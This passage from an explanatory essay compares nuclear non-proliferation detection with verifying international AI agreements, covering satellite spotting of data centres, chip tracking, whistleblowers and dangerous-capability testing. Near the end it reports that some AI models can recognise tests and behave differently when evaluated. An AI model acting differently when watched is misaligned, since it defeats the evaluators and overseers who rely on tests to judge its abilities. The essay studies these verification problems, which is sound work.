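The raid did not start a war. Israel said nothing in public, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, avoid retaliating. As far as outsiders know, Syria never rebuilt the reactor, which was a single building that depended on foreign help. Iraq after Osirak, by contrast, had thousands of people working on its programme and a method it could largely develop at home.

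### Libya and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a company that helped develop centrifuges. He took designs home and led Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his associates also sold centrifuge technology abroad, using middlemen in Europe and Dubai and eventually a factory in Malaysia. Their customers included Iran, North Korea and Libya. According to Burr, the extent of the network's transfers was discovered in 2002–2004.

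Lord Butler's review of British intelligence found that officials suspected in 2000 that A.Q. Khan's network was supplying Libya. British and American agencies kept watching to learn who else was involved, while the network went on delivering. Libya received centrifuges, uranium gas and a bomb design, and ordered parts for 10,000 more centrifuges.

In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Libya approached British intelligence about giving up its banned weapons. The talks moved slowly. In October American and British officials had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where searchers found thousands of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Libya soon let American and British experts visit its weapons sites, and on 19 December it announced that it would give up the programmes. (The searchers had missed one container. It reached Libya the following March, and Libya reported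 it.)

Bush administration officials credited the example of Iraq for Libya's decision to give up its programme. Others pointed out that Libya had wanted to escape sanctions for years and had discussed giving up its chemical weapons in 1999. The seizure of the ship cannot explain why Libya opened the talks, which began seven months earlier. But Libya was still buying centrifuges during the talks, and the seizure proved that outsiders knew about its supplier. After that, Libya had little chance of finishing in secret and little to lose by stopping. As far as inspectors could tell, it had enriched no uranium, and many of its parts were still in their boxes.

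The evidence from Libya also helped expose Khan. In February 2004 he confessed on Pakistani television to selling nuclear technology, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Khan later withdrew the confession and was released from house arrest in 2009.

In a later article, Bas and Coe argue that deals to stop a programme are most likely when it is either rudimentary or close to success. A late deal has to offer the state more, so a state that expects one may refuse an early deal and keep building. Libya's deal was an early one. Other states may have become less willing to accept such a deal after 2011, when NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who was killed. North Korea said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming.

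Of the three countries, the United States had the best information about Pakistan but acted on it least. It needed Pakistan as a partner. Libya wanted something the United States could offer. Neither circumstance protected Syria, and a neighbour was willing to bomb it.

### Whether to show the evidence

A government that wants others to act usually has to show them evidence, which may reveal how it was obtained. After the United States showed India a satellite photograph of Pokhran in 1995, India knew more about what to hide in 1998. The photographs from inside the Syrian reactor could have led Syria to whoever supplied them. Acting on intelligence also reveals it. After officials stopped the BBC China, Khan's associates knew that somebody had been watching their shipments.

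Exposing one programme may also encourage others. Carnegie and Carson give two reasons. A state that learns of many violations may expect less blame for its own, and a state that learns of a rival's bomb may want one for protection. They argue that the United States therefore hides what it knows when it doubts it can stop the programme and fears others would follow. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had the bomb, and it agreed to help keep this quiet. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself."

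Of the 13 cases that Carnegie and Carson examined, the United States kept five hidden: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan, and Iraq before 1990. All 13 fit their theory, though they concede that the Pakistan case has several possible explanations. They also had to infer officials' expectations from documents, already knowing how each case turned out, so the perfect fit deserves some caution.

Governments that keep their evidence secret cannot use it to persuade others. Britain and the United States protested only in private after Pasechnik's defection, so the Soviet government could lie in reply without doing so publicly. The United States told the IAEA about the Syrian reactor only in April 2008, seven months after the raid. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building.

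The deterrence condition can be used to compare the two drawbacks, because deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. Suppose a government that keeps its evidence secret catches half of all programmes but persuades others to act only 20% of the time. A hider then faces a 10% risk of punishment. If showing the evidence raises the chance of action to 60% but teaches hiders enough about evading detection that the government catches only 30% of programmes, the risk rises to 18%. If it catches only 15%, the risk falls to 9%, and secrecy would deter slightly more.

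Inspectors can help governments act on secret intelligence. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that governments often want to reveal violations but fear exposing their sources, and that an international body able to keep secrets can use the intelligence for them. They find that as the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Other changes in the 1990s, such as stronger inspection powers, may explain part of the fall.

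Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing with inspectors essential but risky. A spy agency may lose a source, and inspectors may lose their reputation for independence. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN inspections in Iraq as cover for its own eavesdropping, which seemed to confirm Iraq's long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying.

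A secret tip is most useful when it leads inspectors to evidence they can collect themselves. After Israel stole Iran's nuclear archive, the IAEA was able to report uranium in samples its own inspectors had taken, so nobody had to rely on Israel's claims.

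## Detecting hidden AI projects and hidden AI capability

The problems of detection and warning also arise with artificial intelligence (AI), where either a project or a capability could stay hidden. A state could run a secret AI project in breach of an agreement, much as Iraq secretly enriched uranium. Or a well-known company could train a model that crosses a capability threshold without anyone outside noticing, and perhaps without the company noticing. Satellites and inspectors might find the secret project, but they would be little use for detecting the unnoticed capability, because the company's location is already public.

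Researchers have drafted several agreements that would restrict the most advanced AI, and most of them work by controlling chips, which are easier to count than ideas. Training a large model takes so many calculations that developers run thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022.

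### What a large data centre reveals

A large data centre is hard to overlook. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features an analyst can identify in commercial images at 50 cm resolution. The main hall is usually the biggest building in the area and has a flat, often pale roof. Around it are a substation, rows of identical backup generators, and cooling towers with circular fans several feet across. A hall of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

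Pictures taken over months also show construction. At two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, they did not always match what the companies had announced, so they are a useful independent check even on projects that nobody is hiding.

According to its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI finds AI data centres through news reports, satellite images and its earlier research, then looks for building permits and company disclosures, and finally uses models to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. Its *Google Omaha* (updated in September 2026) estimates that one site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents, draws 237 megawatts for its computers and cost $9 billion. It names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. Analysts of North Korea's enrichment plants can likewise measure a building much better than they can tell what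 goes on inside.

Some researchers think even the measurements are unreliable. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that pictures reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no camera can see the chips, but thinks pictures are good enough for broad estimates of capacity. A broad estimate would often be enough for a treaty, because inspectors who know that a building holds between 100,000 and 300,000 chips have good reason to visit it.

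### The ten-megawatt limit

Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the size at which each proposed detection method stops working. It concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is about 260 times the power a centrifuge plant needs to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

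The main reason is cooling. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it looks more ordinary at smaller sites.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above | Data centres worldwide drawing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres | 335–1,325 |
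| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and offices | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners, which 43% of American commercial buildings have | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts come from a study published in 2023 and are probably too low. Electricity records have the same weakness as pictures. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 MW, but the load could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. A site drawing 0.1 MW is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

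The 10 MW figure is based on a single test. Joshua Clymer, an AI researcher, built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they admit. But a program run on a whole country would also have to examine a vast number of other buildings, and even a low rate of false alarms could produce more suspected sites than inspectors could visit.

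The estimate also assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They stress that little research exists on this.

The amount of computing that a site can hold without being detected will also grow as chips improve. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, which would cut its power use per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. At that rate, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. Even if satellites still found every building above 10 MW, a site just below that threshold could hold more than twice as much computing as it can now.

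### Counting chips at the factory

Because of these difficulties, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advised governments to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Developers were also learning to spread one training run over several sites, so inspectors would learn less from the size of any single building. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none were removed. If engineers can make later chips secure against tampering, the time a chip takes to respond to signals from servers in known places might show roughly where it is.

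The supply chain for chips is very narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three firms make the special memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and that governments could halt production if this tracking failed.

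Chips already sold are harder to trace. Researchers have traced 15.7 million (78%) of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They attribute 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

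Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Researchers have matched only about 15% of the chips to a particular site, although they looked only for large sites.

It is harder to account for AI chips shipped years ago than to monitor new production, and old stocks of plutonium pose a similar difficulty. A million chips is about 5% of the total, while even careful estimates of a country's plutonium can be off by 2% or more. This comparison makes chip counting look slightly more accurate than it is, because the total number of chips is itself an estimate.

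### Research that needs very little computing

A rule about large training runs can also fail because researchers find ways to get the same result with less computing power. According to a 2024 estimate, the amount needed falls to about a third each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train this year would take about 3,300 next year and 1,100 the year after. The site would drop below the size satellites can detect within the first year, or sooner if the trend has sped up since 2024.

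An agreement might therefore restrict the research as well as the chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much computing such research takes. Barnett listed 36 improvements in training methods used in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and worked out from the original papers what hardware the researchers had used. About half needed no more computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, trained their models on one machine with eight older, much weaker chips.

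Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, takes this finding as a warning. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and calls such clusters "effectively undetectable", though they are larger than most people own. One proposed treaty would have inspectors monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, but the smallest site that satellites reliably find is about 600 times that size.

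The position may be less hopeless than that, for several reasons. Barnett's 36 improvements span many years, and the later ones generally needed more hardware, with the amount roughly doubling each year. On that trend, the typical new improvement will need a little over 200 H100s in 2026 and about 1,000 in 2028. Even the 2026 figure is more than a single machine in an office, though still far too small to see from space.

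The published papers also leave out failed experiments, which may have used a lot of computing, though researchers short of chips would probably have wasted less of it. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Scher points out that testing whether an idea works at scale takes more chips, which makes a project easier to detect.

Scher also proposes a check that does not depend on finding the small cluster. A secret group that discovers a better training method still wants a large cluster to use it on, and inspectors would be watching the large ones. They could review the code of each big training run and ask about any unpublished method. To evade this check, the group would need its own large hidden site.

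### Whistleblowers, interviews and inspections

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement on large-scale AI. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

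The equipment could show in detail what known chips are doing, but much of it still needs years of development. It also shares the old weakness of safeguards, since it covers only declared chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because they think a determined state could evade them.

Workers could start reporting hidden AI projects immediately. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, and those lists omit many of the staff who built and ran the data centres. By comparison, South Africa's bomb programme reportedly never employed more than 300 people at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments interview researchers, data-centre operators, hardware sellers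 and cooling technicians. It suggests that leaders present reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty.

Scher lists 28 possible measures and ranks whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. One model is the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would add asylum for informants and their families. A model for inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse. The convention is a precedent for writing such a power into a treaty, but no member has ever used it. The IAEA's experience with special inspections was not much better.

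AI projects give informants less time than bomb programmes do. If 300 people each have a one-in-1,000 chance a year of telling an outsider, the secret has a 55% chance of lasting two years, which may be long enough to train a model. AI projects may also come to need fewer people. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A project that once needed hundreds of engineers might then need only chips, managers and maintenance staff, which is partly why Scher calls secret data centres the hardest challenge.

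Informants also have to be believed, and intelligence agencies accepted the source known as Curveball's false claims about Iraqi mobile biological weapons laboratories without adequate checking. Others can test a claim about a hidden computing cluster because it gives a location.

These powers also carry risks. A government could use software that checks researchers' computers for forbidden work to monitor them for other reasons. Scher warns that careless verification could lead to political repression or the suppression of legitimate research, and considers whistleblower programmes among the least dangerous options.

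### Data centres under the sea

Several writers on verification have worried about data centres on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It concludes that a rich state could, slowly and at great expense, but that doing so would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed.

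An underwater cluster of 100,000 chips could be powered and cooled, but repairs would be unmanageable. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If breakdowns rise in proportion to the number of chips, the larger cluster would stop about every half an hour, and many of the faults need somebody to unplug a part or clean it. The cluster would also draw 150–200 MW, far more than existing projects do. A partly submerged Chinese facility near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

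Once an underwater site was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its electrical equipment from 5–20 km away, but ships and wind farms make much the same sound. The site would be easiest to detect before it started running. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20–30 of them can handle the power cables it would need. Few shipyards can make the pressure vessels, and satellites can watch those yards. Maintenance would later bring ships back to the same spot repeatedly, which could also reveal it.

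Teague and colleagues think hidden sites on land are the more likely danger. Their result fits the history of nuclear programmes, in which builders and suppliers often left clearer traces than the finished plant did.

### What one study of nuclear inspection recommended in 2023

In a 2023 history of nuclear verification, Baker considered its lessons for AI and was cautiously optimistic. Baker thought that, with some preparation, the main political obstacles to verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome.

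One obstacle was that companies would fear inspectors might steal their models, as states had feared for the secrets of their weapons. American and Russian inspectors solved a version of this problem by counting a missile's warheads under soft covers, which showed how many there were but not how they were made. Baker hoped for an equivalent in AI chips, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity that inspectors could check without reading the model. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed secure versions of such features among the problems engineers had to solve.

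Baker also recommended starting with a weak system that governments could strengthen later. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. But early agreements can be hard to change. The negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement of the early 1970s seem to have assumed that intelligence agencies would report any secret plant, and that few states could master the whole fuel cycle alone. When those assumptions failed, the agreement was hard to revise. An AI treaty that fixed a limit in numbers of chips would depend on an assumption about how much computing a dangerous model needs, which could also prove wrong.

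The study considered only training on thousands of specialised chips, which was a reasonable choice in 2023. Detecting such training now looks like the easier part of the problem, because of Barnett's finding about small experiments and the prospect of AI systems doing the research.

### A known company with an unknown capability

An AI capability can also be hidden without a secret project. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger precautions when a model reaches one. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give meaningful help to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats. It reached the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a new, highly dangerous threat. Companies have set comparable thresholds for cyberattacks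 and for automating AI research.

A threshold of this kind is much vaguer than 25 kg of uranium-235. Nobody can test it directly, since that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon. Developers instead give the model written questions about laboratory work, ask specialists to probe it for dangerous advice, or compare how well people do on harmless versions of a task with and without its help. Somebody then has to judge from the results whether the model has the ability that the threshold describes.

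Tests are easiest to interpret when a model fails them. A model that cannot answer questions that any useful assistant to a weapon-maker would have to answer is probably below the weapons threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence, because answering questions is easier than guiding a person through months of work. Once a model passes all the simple tests, its developer no longer has its best evidence that the model is safe, but still has no proof that it is dangerous. Anthropic reached that point in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. OpenAI took a similar precaution with another system two months later.

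Tests can also understate what a model can do. Suppose it succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts. Testers who let it try ten times will see no success 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904). A user who lets it try 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one success, though the user must be able to tell which attempt worked. Testers may also give the model worse instructions or fewer tools than a determined user would. Later training or better software can add abilities the model lacked when it was tested.

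Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Scher notes that testers lack methods that hold up against increasingly test-aware models, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report from April 2026. Scher also writes that it is not currently feasible to put an upper limit on what a model can do. Test results can therefore show that a model has an ability, or give a reason to investigate further, but cannot prove that an ability is absent. As with any search that finds nothing, the strength of a negative result depends on how likely the test was to detect the ability if the model had it.

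Scher and Thiergart explain that outside testers also need to know that the company has given them the model it actually uses, and the company needs to know that the testers will not leak it. Secure hardware might eventually meet both needs, but it would not make the tests any better.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Outsiders can usually test only the models a company shows them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal standard, and said it would not release anything so capable at mathematics for several months. The public knows about these gaps between internal and released models because OpenAI chose to disclose them, so they are weak evidence of how long or how large other gaps have been.

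The gap matters more when a company uses the model for its own research. Baker and colleagues note that a project that used its AI only internally might have no visible effect on the economy or on science until much later. Nobody outside would see unusual products or hear from surprised customers.

The law now requires companies to disclose some large AI projects. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training, which can be before the training ends. The company must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, with the Commission's power to fine companies for breaching them starting in August 2026.

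California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish how they set and test their thresholds for catastrophic risk, along with a report for each new model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

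One provision covers models that a company has not released. It requires the largest developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so the state may learn of a danger without the public finding out.

Both laws start from what the company reports, as safeguards did before 1991, and neither makes a company let outsiders test a model before releasing it. A company that honestly underrates its model can comply in full and still tell the government nothing useful. Fixed limits on training also lose their grip as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, what takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below the limit in either law. (Developers will also train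 larger models, which the limits will still catch.)

### How far the weapons analogy holds

The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest where AI depends on physical things. Advanced chips, like fissile material, are hard to make and easy to count at the source. Baker noted that their supply chain is more concentrated than uranium's. But a bomb needs about as much uranium-235 today as it did in 1945, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If the significant quantity of uranium-235 fell threefold each year, it would go from 25 kg to under 1 kg in three years, and the IAEA would have to keep rewriting its inspection plans soon after finishing them. Chips also leave nothing like the dust that exposed Kalaye Electric, so an inspector who swabbed an empty server room would not learn what had run there.

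Civilian uses make covert work harder to detect in both weapons and AI. Iran could say that its uranium enriched to 20% was for a research reactor, and a state with a hall full of chips could say that it was forecasting the weather or serving a chatbot. The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the closer parallel to AI, since the same fermenters made medicines and weapons, and permitted and forbidden AI work may differ by only a few lines of code.

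A nuclear test ends any doubt about whether a state has a bomb, but no comparable public event occurs when an AI model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The developer may run the decisive test in a data centre that was already busy, where it would be one more computation. The closest equivalent to a public test is the model's release, which happens only if the company chooses. Even a government with excellent strategic warning, which fully expected a dangerous model within the year, might therefore have no tactical warning of its arrival.

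The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest here because a trained model can be copied. A state that stole a centrifuge design still had to build thousands of centrifuges and find tons of uranium, as Libya learned. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than were needed to train it. Some smaller models run on consumer hardware. Scher doubts that companies' security would hold against a well-resourced state. Inspectors in South Africa could weigh the uranium from six dismantled bombs and be fairly sure where it all was, but nobody could account for every copy of a model in this way.

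Detection serves a different purpose for AI models than for bombs. Finding a bomb programme in time can be enough, because the material stays where it is until somebody moves it. But the lead time that matters for a model may end on the day it is stolen, and its owner may not know about the theft.

The last difference is that an AI developer may not know what its model can do. Iraq's engineers knew that their separators were producing uranium enriched to 4%, and India's scientists knew that their devices were in the shafts, so an informant could have told inspectors either fact. If nobody at an AI company knows that its model has a capability, interviews, polygraphs and whistleblower rewards cannot reveal it, and the threat of punishment cannot deter the company from exceeding a limit unknowingly.

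In that respect, an unnoticed ability is more like the polluted lake than the secret enrichment plant, and the obvious remedy is better measurement. But if a model behaves differently when it is being tested, finding its abilities involves some of the same difficulty as finding what an adversary is hiding, even when everyone at the company is honest.
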